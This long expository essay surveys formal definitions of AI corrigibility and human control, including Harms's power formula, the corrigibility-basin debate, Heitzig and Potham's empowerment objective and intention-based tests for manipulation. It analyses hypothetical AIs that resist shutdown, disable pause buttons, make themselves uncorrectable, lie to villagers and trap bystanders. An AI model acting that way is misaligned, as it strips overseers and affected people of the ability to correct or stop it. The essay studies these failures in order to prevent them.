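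Extending the formula over time causes more trouble. The simplest extension calculates a score for the principal at each time step and takes the average. Harms found three faults with it:

- If she tells the AI to make paperclips and later changes her mind, the person who gave the first order still counts as much as the person she has become. No number of later orders can cancel it.
- Shutting down when asked deprives all her future selves of a powerful assistant. The formula assumes they might value anything, so her saying that she will never want the AI again makes no difference.
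- If the AI had always done nothing, she would probably have replaced it with another AI, and over many years that AI might have changed her values. The similarity term then gives the real AI a reason to make the same changes.

An example with invented numbers shows the second fault. Suppose the principal asks for shutdown on the first of ten days, and an AI gives her 40 units of power on each day that it runs and obeys her. If it obeys the request, it scores 40 on the first day and 0 on the other nine, an average of 4. If it ignores her on the first day and obeys on the other nine, it averages 36. An AI built to maximise her power over time would therefore refuse to shut down.

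Harms suggests giving much more weight to the present. The AI would estimate what time it is from its clock, memory and surroundings, and weight each moment by the probability that it is the present. The more certain it was of the time, the more it would serve only the principal's current values and orders. He also suggests changing the baseline to one in which the AI does nothing for just the present moment. As an example, he imagines an AI with a tiny chance of freezing for one minute. The freeze would hardly affect its principal's values, so the AI could build her a fortress on request without a penalty.

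Another reader doubted that an AI concerned only with today would stay that way, because it might alter itself so that its future self kept serving today's principal and ignored tomorrow's. Harms thought the answer depended on what the principal's order revealed about her. He agreed that the AI might make itself uncorrectable to carry out the order "make paperclips" if nearly everyone who would give that order cared only about paperclips. He described his work on time as a starting point and not a solution.

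### The minus sign

The flaw that led Harms to abandon the formula is in the definition of power itself. To see it, suppose that Alice's action reveals exactly which values she is acting on, and that the AI is capable enough to bring about any outcome. Its behaviour is then a function $f$ with two inputs. The first is the values it detects in her by other means, and the second is the values her action expresses. The definition becomes

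$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big].$$

The two inputs come from separate draws in the first term, so they will usually differ, but they always match in the second term. The second term is subtracted, so the AI gains when a match leads to an outcome that $v$ rates badly.

In 2024 Harms found the second term somewhat worrying and wrote that it probably needed more thought. But he reasoned that the AI has access only to $v'$ in that term, so it couldn't do much to aim at outcomes that are terrible by $v$ in particular. He later realised that it can aim at outcomes almost everybody would hate. When $v$ and $v'$ happen to be the same, the two terms are equal and cancel, so doing this carries no penalty.

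A small invented example has two possible sets of values, each with probability 1/2. A tea lover values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and a coffee lover the reverse. Both value a ruined world at −10. Compare an obedient AI, which serves whatever the person orders, with a wrecker, which serves the order if it conflicts with the person's values and ruins the world if it agrees with them:

| Values doing the scoring ($v$) | Randomly drawn values ($v'$) | Obedient AI | Wrecker |
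|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Tea | Coffee | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Coffee | Tea | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| *Average* | | *0.5* | *5.5* |

The wrecker scores eleven times as much as the obedient AI. It serves people well only when they order something they don't want. Real people usually order what they want, so it would ruin the world almost every time. Harms expects an AI maximising his formula to make itself uncorrectable and then turn as much of the universe as it can into whatever people with typical values most dislike.

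The wrecker needs some way to detect values apart from the order. But Harms had already noticed in 2024 that the minus sign encourages a kind of spite that doesn't require such detection. Suppose an AI serves the drink a person orders and also spoils the other drink so badly that someone who preferred it would rate the result at −5. The person who ordered is just as happy as before, yet the AI's score rises from 0.5 to 3. This is because the formula compares her outcome with what she would have got by acting on different values, and the AI has made those alternatives worse.

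Harms considered two patches. The first removes the second term altogether:

$$\text{power}'(x)=\mathbb{E}[v(d)]$$

The second keeps a baseline but introduces a third random draw, $v^*$, so that the values the AI detects are no longer tied to the action in either term. In the simplified notation, this gives

$$\text{power}^*=\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v^*,v'))\big].$$

Applied to the drinks, the three versions give these scores:

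| What the AI does | Original | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the order | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the world when order and values agree | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Serves the order and spoils the other drink | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both patches make the wrecker score less than the obedient AI, but Harms accepts neither. The first works badly when an order is ambiguous, because the AI then scores highest by serving typical values. If most values favour an AI that gathers resources and influence, it might gather them until its principal clarified the order. The patch also gives an AI credit for outcomes that most people like even if their choices had no effect on those outcomes, whereas the original formula gives such an AI zero.

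Harms finds the second patch too complicated, dislikes that it keeps the minus sign, and doubts that it captures what power means. The last row of the table supports his worry about the sign, since the formula still rewards spite. He also warns that a formula can't stop an AI from detecting values that it is able to detect. If designers select a policy using a model in which the AI can't detect those values, they can't know what the policy will do in a world where the AI can.

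The flaw went unnoticed for about seventeen months. Harms found it while working on a toy problem that a reader had asked about, and as far as he knew, none of his colleagues had checked the mathematics seriously. In June 2025, five months before he reported the flaw, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed several ways to train corrigible models. One was to reward models according to a formal metric of corrigibility, for which the paper cited Harms's 2024 work. A sufficiently capable model trained successfully on the original formula would have learned to prefer the wrecker's policy.

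Harms had warned in 2024 against building training around his formulas, which would take too much computing power to calculate exactly in any realistic setting. He trusted people to recognise uncorrectable behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusted an equation, and preferred to train an AI on carefully chosen examples.

### Why only one goal?

The argument for giving an AI a single goal doesn't depend on the formula. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms gave the example of an AI whose task is to make the world good. If its developers try to shut it down, it can reason that the world will be worse without it and resist. Asking the AI to be corrigible as well gives it two conflicting goals. Harms thinks earlier attempts to make agents accept shutdown failed largely for this reason, and that the conflict disappears if corrigibility is the AI's only goal.

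A useful AI must also do other tasks, and under this plan it does them because its principal asks. Potham and Harms give the example of a principal who tells an AI to draw cats. The pictures themselves don't affect anyone's ability to correct the AI, but giving orders is one of the ways she corrects it, so ignoring even one would reduce her power. The AI therefore draws the cats and tells her that doing so will use up some of the art supplies.

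McCluskey (2024), in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, makes the case more cautiously. He argues that corrigibility is simple enough for an AI to learn in training, and that AI companies are on course to give their systems goals that conflict with it. He sees corrigibility as a way to gain time during a dangerous period and is unsure whether it makes sense as a long-term strategy.

An AI with no values of its own will also help its principal do wrong. In one training example from Potham and Harms, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history. They label the refusal *not* corrigible because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power. They want certification for principals, legal liability, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. These technical limits look like an exception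 to the single goal, since the principal can't correct a limit that no order can lift.

In *0. CAST*, Harms acknowledges that corrigible AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse and says that only wise representatives should control a superintelligent one. This leaves open who the representatives should be and what the AI should do when they disagree.

### Are near misses recoverable?

Training is unlikely to produce a perfectly corrigible AI, so the plan depends heavily on what happens when developers get close. Most goals give an AI a reason to protect those goals from change. Harms argued in 2024 that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't. A nearly corrigible AI should therefore help its developers find and fix its remaining faults, making each version a little better than the last. He called this an attractor basin, like a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom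 from any starting point. The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that this process can begin once an AI is close enough to corrigible.

Harms was never confident that the process would work. He told Wiblin to imagine an AI that is 99% concerned with being corrigible and 1% with making paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would be terrible by the first standard and wonderful by the second, and he didn't know which would determine the AI's choice. The 1% can outweigh the 99% if escaping is valuable enough by the second standard. For example, if staying corrigible is worth 100 on the first scale and escaping is worth 100,000 on the second, the weighted values are 99 for staying and 1,000 for escaping.

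The main argument against the basin comes from Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute. He agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers can reach it by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares the task to designing a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears there. Whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on how well they understand storms, rust and metal fatigue, which they can't learn about from more tests on the lake.

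Gillen describes flaws that might show up only after an AI has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. For example, an AI might behave well by imagining whether an overseer would approve, but do this only when the overseer would know more than it does. Once the AI knew more than any human, it would stop, and no earlier test would have shown the problem.

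Gillen thinks current training methods make this worse. When developers see bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but the developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Gillen accepts that each repair slightly improves the odds, but he expects the benefit to run out once the visible faults are gone, and he considers this route almost certain to fail.

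Harms had already changed his mind on much of this, partly because of conversations with Gillen. In November 2025 he wrote that the basin metaphor blurs the difference between how close an AI's behavior is to perfect corrigibility and how much the AI would have to change to get there. An AI that behaves almost correctly might still need an entirely different architecture, and a change that large could just as easily make it less corrigible. He also came to expect that, without a much better theory of how minds work, developers would run out of visible faults to fix long before their AI was robustly corrigible.

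He still thinks people are more likely to recover from a small error in making an AI corrigible than from a small error in giving it human values, which could be catastrophic and which the AI would defend. He also thinks corrigibility is simpler to specify than human values, and that mixing it with other goals is a mistake. But he would prefer that nobody build such an AI until researchers understand alignment better.

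There is little evidence from real systems on either side. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, essentially no empirical work had followed from Harms's proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs. Potham and Harms had outlined some experiments, including tests of whether corrigible behaviour survives as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Such tests would be useful, but even good results in all of them would only show how a model behaves under test conditions, which are the lake in Gillen's analogy.

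Some readers think the difficulty has been overstated. One replied to Harms that corrigibility needn't last forever to be useful, since a moderately capable AI that honestly warned its developers about their plans would be better than one that flattered them. Another asked Gillen why an AI couldn't notice a problem developing in itself and report it before it took hold. Gillen answered that most such changes would happen too quickly, as when a person examines a habit and immediately stops endorsing it. The reader replied that people often lose their religious faith gradually, with doubts that a pastor could notice. Gillen accepted the comparison, with the developers as the pastor, and agreed that they might sometimes intervene before the AI lost its loyalty.

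## What if control should belong to many people?

Shutdown instructability involves only one human, who makes the requests and whose utility counts. Harms's measure covers only the principal's power. But a hospital's AI affects nurses, patients and visitors. An AI can do everything its principal wants and still leave other people with fewer options.

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, who also worked with Harms, propose an AI whose only objective is to increase and protect the power of everyone it affects. They described a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and tried it in a small simulated world. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised version from axioms, which are requirements they think any acceptable formula should meet.

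### From goals to bits of power

A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world that a person $h$ might want to bring about. The first layer of the measure is her capability to attain it from the current state $s$:

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{if not, and events continue}\\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without it}\end{cases}$$

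Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a number slightly below 1, so $C$ is the probability that she reaches the goal, with a small deduction for delay. The axioms require that $C$ depend only on what is likely to happen, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that it be calculated step by step from later states. More than one formula satisfies these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

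The second layer adds up her capabilities over all the goals she might have:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

This is her individual power in bits. The main axioms behind it are:

- Every goal counts alike.
- A goal she can't reach adds nothing.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises her power, so reliability is worth something.
- Delaying everything equally doesn't change which of two situations gives her more power.
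- If her life splits into two unconnected parts, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

Together with a few technical conditions, these imply the formula above, with $\zeta > 1$. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. With that value, a person who can choose freely among several outcomes scores as far above zero as she would score below zero if chance alone picked the outcome.

Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons. In one version, the first button always gives tea and the second always gives coffee. In the other, the first button gives tea or juice on the toss of a coin, and the second gives coffee or milk. Leaving out delay and counting each drink as one goal, her power is:

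| The buttons give | Goals and her chance of each | Sum with $\zeta = 2$ | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure outcomes | 2 goals, chance 1 | 2 × 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| Two coin tosses | 4 goals, chance 1/2 | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 bits |

The second machine can produce more drinks, but she can't rely on getting any of them. Both machines have a channel capacity of one bit, because in each case the drink shows which button she pressed.

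To calculate these chances, the AI needs a model of how people behave. It has to predict what somebody who wanted tea would do, including whether she would misread the label. An off switch with swapped labels therefore gives an unsuspecting user no power. But the AI doesn't need to know whether she actually wants tea, because the sum covers every goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals because they argue that goals change and that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal.

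The behaviour model also stops the AI from offering as many options as possible. If people make more mistakes with longer menus, the best length is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is 19 options. She would then pick the right one only 53% of the time, so the best length by this formula still allows many mistakes in return for variety.

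A more serious weakness is that this measure, like Turner's, can reward trivial choices, because it counts every goal equally. An AI could raise her score by replacing the off switch with two choices about the colour of its casing. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, for instance if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. Weighting the goals by importance would bring back people's values, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

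### Adding up power across people and time

The third layer combines everybody's power at one moment:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The formula treats people anonymously, rises whenever anybody gains power, and favours transfers from the powerful to the less powerful. Somebody with unlimited power adds nothing to it. The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly it penalises inequality.

Suppose $\xi = 1$, Ann has 1 bit of power and Ben has 2. An AI could raise Ben to 10 bits by taking away Ann's only choice. The plain total would rise from 3 bits to 10, but $P$ would fall from 0.42 to just below 0, so the AI has reason to leave Ann alone.

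But Ann's protection has limits. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \leq 2^{\xi}-1$, no gain to $k$ other people who each have one bit can make up for taking one person's last bit. With $\xi = 1$, this protects Ann against gains to only one other person. The AI would take her last bit if doing so let two others each go from 1 bit to more than 2. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, $\xi$ would have to be at least 33.

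The last layer, $L$, extends the measure over the future. It gives somewhat less weight to later power, and it scores steady power above power that comes and goes, and certain power above uncertain power. The AI then *softly* maximises $L$, choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the AI is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to take it, or 32 times with $\beta_r = 5$. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because their formula almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised it might ruin those aspects.

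### What such an AI would do

This AI has an incentive to follow a person's orders, even though nobody tells it to. If it ignored her orders, she couldn't use them to attain anything, and her power would be lower. It also has an incentive to commit in advance to particular responses, because knowing what each order will do lets her plan better, which increases her power.

The AI also has reason to check before acting. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants either A or B and says the wrong one 10% of the time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, her capability for each goal is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once, and very slightly less if it asks twice. So the AI asks once and then obeys. When an action is irreversible, waiting also lets her keep the ability to choose for longer. But the AI can't wait forever, because then she would never get what she asked for.

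Heitzig and Potham prove the results on commitments and confirmation for small models with one human. They also hypothesize that the AI will follow helpful social norms and usually divide resources equally.

Their 2025 experiment also had only one human, stuck behind a locked door on a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce useful help in a simple case, but the experiment doesn't test how the AI shares power among people, which is the main thing the aggregate adds.

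### When it would refuse to stop

Heitzig and Potham concede that their AI might prevent people from pausing or destroying it. In their model, a person has $y$ bits of power while the AI runs and only $x$ bits without it. A working pause button gives her one more bit, because she can then have the AI paused or running. But every pause costs her the AI's help. If the AI expects her to pause it with probability $p$ at each step, they find that it keeps the button enabled when roughly

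$$p\,(y-x)<1.$$

An AI that adds ten bits to her power would therefore put up with a pause about one step in ten.

This figure looks too generous. The calculation in their appendix penalises low power according to the number of bits itself, whereas their definition of $L$ uses 2 raised to that number. If one applies the definition as they state it, with $\xi$ and the corresponding parameter for time both set to 1, the condition becomes

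$$p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)<1.$$

The same AI would then leave the pause button working only if it expected her to use it less than once in 1,023 steps. Raising $\xi$ to 2 lowers this threshold to about once in 350,000 steps. A higher $\xi$ better protects a person's last choice from being outweighed by other people's gains, but it also makes the AI disable the pause button in more cases.

The AI considers a destroy button worse, because pressing it would make her lose the AI's help permanently. The AI leaves that button working only if it thinks she is very unlikely to press it. Harms found a similar fault when he extended his own measure over time.

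The AI may also deceive people if it can give them false beliefs about one another's behaviour and true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. For example, two villages that share a lake might each be willing to limit fishing only if they expect the other to do the same. If neither expects this, the AI could tell each village that the other has already agreed. Both would then fish less and have more fish in later years. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI expects, which would discourage such lies.

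Heitzig and Potham also say it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured by $L$. But the AI calculates $L$ from its own model of the world. If the AI adds two bits to a person's power but wrongly believes it adds twenty, it will disable the button, and she will lose her means of correcting the mistake. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

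This AI is not correctable by the standards of Soares and colleagues or of Carey and Everitt. It tolerates correction only while it thinks little would be lost. Even when it prefers to obey, soft maximisation leaves some chance that it won't, and obedience requires certainty. A binding commitment to stop on request would remove that chance, but the AI has no reason to make one when it would rather disable the button. Carey and Everitt's manipulate-invert chatbot gets the maximum score on this measure, as it does on Harms's.

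Two of Heitzig and Potham's further suggestions might help. One is to make the AI assume a small probability that it will break down or start minimising human power. This should discourage it from making people dependent on it and might give it a reason to keep a destroy button. The other is to use $L$ as a limit on an AI that otherwise serves a particular principal. They haven't worked out how either change would affect the buttons.

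### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers only its user can harm other people as a side effect. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put two simulated humans, a user and a bystander, on a small grid with an assistant. The assistant tried to increase the user's influence and ignored the bystander. Each human earned a reward for reaching a star, and in some layouts had to collect a key first. They weren't competing, since both could stand on the star at once.

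The assistant didn't know where the user or the bystander wanted to go. Yang and colleagues trained it with four objectives, including an estimate of the user's empowerment and a count of the places the user could reach. Its abilities varied by layout. In two layouts it moved around the grid, and it could push and pull boxes in one but only push them in the other. In the other two layouts it had no body and could move any box, and in one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

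The bystander lost influence in all four layouts and with all four objectives. In the first layout, the assistant pushed a box into a narrow hallway and left it there, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside. Where the assistant could freeze the bystander, it learned to do so increasingly often during training, although its objective didn't include the bystander. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much, so limiting an AI's abilities doesn't necessarily limit its side effects.

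Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the first layout by moving the key and the star. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant of their own. A company that sells assistants would therefore have a commercial reason to leave bystanders out of the sum.

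Yang and colleagues designed the grids by hand around a bottleneck and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as clear as possible. They note that disempowerment doesn't happen in every layout, so the 106 out of 110 figure shouldn't be read as a rate for real settings. The experiments do show that the harm requires only a shared resource that the AI can block, not hostility or conflicting goals.

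These assistants maximised influence and didn't take orders, but obeying orders wouldn't have protected the bystander. An assistant that traps a bystander but stops as soon as its user tells it to can satisfy every condition of shutdown instructability, because none of those conditions covers the bystander.

### Who may press the button?

One could extend the definition by giving each affected person a stop request and a utility function. The system can then obey everyone by shutting down if anyone asks, because obedience concerns only requests to stop. If each person is vigilant and the system is cautious towards each of them, Carey and Everitt's proof applies to each person separately, and nobody's expected utility is worse than neutral.

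The drawback is that anybody can deprive everyone else of the system. Suppose a hundred people each independently have a 1% chance of asking for shutdown by mistake on a given day. The probability that the system stays on all day is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Requiring a majority vote would keep it running, but the guarantee would then fail for the minority, because the system could keep running even if they were vigilant and asked for shutdown.

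This solution also works only for shutdown. If one person orders the heating turned up and another orders it turned down, the AI can't obey both. Heitzig and Potham avoid specifying whose order wins by letting the AI weigh everyone's power, but this also gives it grounds to refuse a stop request. The more people depend on the AI, the more power one person's pause would take from the others.

### Obedient systems and a powerless society

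People could collectively lose control even if every AI did exactly what its principal asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. That need gives workers influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A government funded by taxes has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably cooperative, and conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd.

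If AI does most of the work, governments and companies no longer depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition pushes each company and government to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that keep humans involved fall behind.

The obvious remedies can create the same problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. This can happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur even while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

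Kulveit and colleagues base their case on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They predict a break with that record because AI could replace people in nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over only particular tasks. To detect such a break, they propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complex legislation is becoming.

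One doesn't have to accept the whole forecast to see the difficulty for definitions with one principal. Take an invented town with a hundred business owners. Each can replace their staff with an obedient AI, which earns that owner 3. But the lost wages mean fewer customers, which costs every owner in town 0.05 for each business that does this. If all hundred do it, each owner ends up with

$$3 - 100(0.05) = -2.$$

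If only one owner shuts their AI down, that owner loses the 3, still bears the cost of the other 99, and ends up at −4.95. A vigilant owner therefore never asks for shutdown, even though all the owners would return to 0 if they shut their AIs down together. Each AI is obedient. Each also passes both versions of non-obstruction for its owner's present goals, since the owner is better off with it on than off.

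Each AI does violate caution, because shutting down any one of them leaves its owner far below zero. But the other 99 AIs created that situation, and no change to a single AI would fix it. The definitions give a more sensible answer if we treat the hundred AIs as one system and the town as its principal. Stopping is then worth 0 and carrying on is worth −2, so a vigilant town would ask for shutdown. The town needs some way to make that request, such as a council with authority over all the businesses.

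A broader account of control describes what the town is missing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that wouldn't have come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A person, an organised group or humanity as a whole can have control. The goals form a hierarchy. Operational goals, such as delivering a parcel today, serve tactical goals, which serve long-term strategic goals. Above these are the ideals that explain why anybody wants the rest.

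Control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. Each owner in the town has full operational control over an AI, but the town has no control over whether its economy supports its residents. A person can also give up operational control by letting an AI manage all her appointments, yet still decide what to do with her life.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check can no longer do their job reliably. An off switch that lets each user stop their AI at once does little for the courts, which don't own any of the systems.

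Their definition is too loose to serve as a test, because whoever sets a goal decides what counts as plausible and reliable. In practice, it is useful for showing what a claim of human control has to specify. A company that certifies its AI as shutdown instructable tells a buyer that one principal can stop one system. To claim human control, the company would also have to say who else the system affects, whether those people can stop it, and which of their goals they could still pursue if every competitor bought the same product.

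## How can a definition tell manipulation from honest advice?

An overseer needs good information to decide when to stop an AI, and much of it may come from the AI itself. An AI that could never influence her judgement couldn't warn her about anything. A definition of human control therefore has to specify which kinds of influence it allows.

An invented case makes the main proposals easier to compare. A hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations, and every quarter a manager decides whether to keep it. This quarter it has worked well, apart from two double bookings. If she hears nothing from the system, she will switch it off. It can send her one of three messages, and any of them would lead her to keep it running:

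- an *honest report* with all the figures and both mistakes;
- a *slanted report* with the same figures but no mention of the mistakes;
- a *guilt plea* with no figures, which asks how she could throw away her colleagues' work.

Keeping the system is worth 1 to the manager, and switching it off is worth 0. In training, the AI earns 10 for staying on and loses 1 for writing any message, so it earns 9 if it writes a message and 0 if it stays silent.

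Most people would call the honest report advice and the guilt plea manipulation. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition doesn't distinguish between them, because it depends only on whether she asks for a stop when she needs one, and here she doesn't need one.

### Removing the gain from influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an AI so that it gains nothing through its effect on the human. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. Its example is a person's political beliefs, and the manager's opinion of the scheduling system would be another.

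Their causal diagram has two kinds of route from the AI's action to its reward. One runs through ordinary parts of the world, such as how many operations take place. The other runs through the delicate part, such as what the manager thinks. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the purposes of training, Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow through which the action could reach the delicate part, directly or indirectly. They then score each action $a$ by

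$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

Here $R$ is the AI's total reward, $Z$ is the delicate part, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value $Z$ would have had if the AI had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead. The paper proves that an AI trained on this score has no incentive to control $Z$.

In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, while taking the long way earns 1. The new score treats the person as still on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

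The same method gives a worse result in the hospital. With silence as the default action, the score is calculated as if the manager will switch the system off whatever she receives. Every message then scores −1 and silence scores 0, so the AI sends nothing and she switches off a system worth keeping. With the honest report as the default, the score is calculated as if she will keep the system whatever she receives. Every message then scores 9 and silence scores 10, so the AI again sends nothing. Both defaults remove the AI's reason to inform her along with its reason to manipulate her.

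*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) found this problem in a small game. One player sees a number and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The first player earns a reward if the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. With path-specific training, the first player learned nothing, because all its reward came through the other player's decision.

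An AI with no incentive to influence anyone can also mislead people by accident. Suppose the hospital requires a report every quarter, and the AI is penalized 1 for a full report but 0.1 for writing "All normal". An AI with a path-specific objective will send "All normal" even after a disastrous quarter because the penalty is smaller, and the manager will keep a system she would otherwise have switched off.

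Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and they consider stability hard to prove. In one of their experiments, a simulated recommender system chose articles for users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

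### Asking what the AI intended

The law and everyday morality often distinguish between harming someone on purpose and harming them by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, try to make this distinction exact. Under their definition, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

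Their formal version compares the action $a$ with a reference set of alternatives $a'$. The agent intends to affect an outcome $O$ if, once $O$ is fixed at the value that $a$ would give it, some alternative is at least as good as $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\leq\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a',\, O_a)\big].$$

The utility $u$ and the probabilities are the agent's own. $O$ can contain several outcomes, but it must be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if any of them is left out. This requirement excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Louis bombs a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus and gain an inheritance. Sibella is at the table too, but Louis would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't hurt her, so he doesn't intend to kill her.

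We can treat silence as the scheduling system's only alternative. The honest report earns 9, but silence would earn 10 if the system were certain to stay on anyway. By this definition, the AI therefore sends the report in order to affect the manager's decision. The same is true of the slanted report and the guilt plea, so the definition doesn't distinguish the honest report from either of them. Human advisers usually intend to affect decisions too, and people don't consider that dishonest in itself.

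The result also depends on the reference set. If we add the guilt plea to the alternatives, the inequality holds before any outcomes are fixed, because the plea earns the same 9 as the honest report. The minimal set of outcomes is then empty, so the AI no longer counts as intending to affect the decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. They suggest including the default action in the reference set, and sometimes the choice that society considers moral.

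Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in this approach. Suppose a recommender system earns a reward whenever its user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending to *bring about* an outcome, which requires that outcome to be the best possible. By that definition, the system intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues instead tie intention to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

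They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility, which is the same condition as for an incentive. Cutting that path in training, as Farquhar and colleagues do, therefore removes both the incentive and the intention to influence people, whether honestly or not.

Applying either definition requires knowing what the AI believes and values, which is hard to find out by examining a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the AI changes what it does. The hospital could guarantee that the scheduling system would stay on regardless of what it wrote, and tell the system so. If it then stopped sending reports, it had been sending them in order to stay on. The test matches the original definition if the AI would act optimally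 under any change to its environment and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Under the test, this change means the model had intended to get the user an ambulance.

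Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The tester meant the extra sentence to change only what the user knew, but it probably also drew attention to what the text was about. That is a likelier explanation for the refusal than the literal reading, which is that the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

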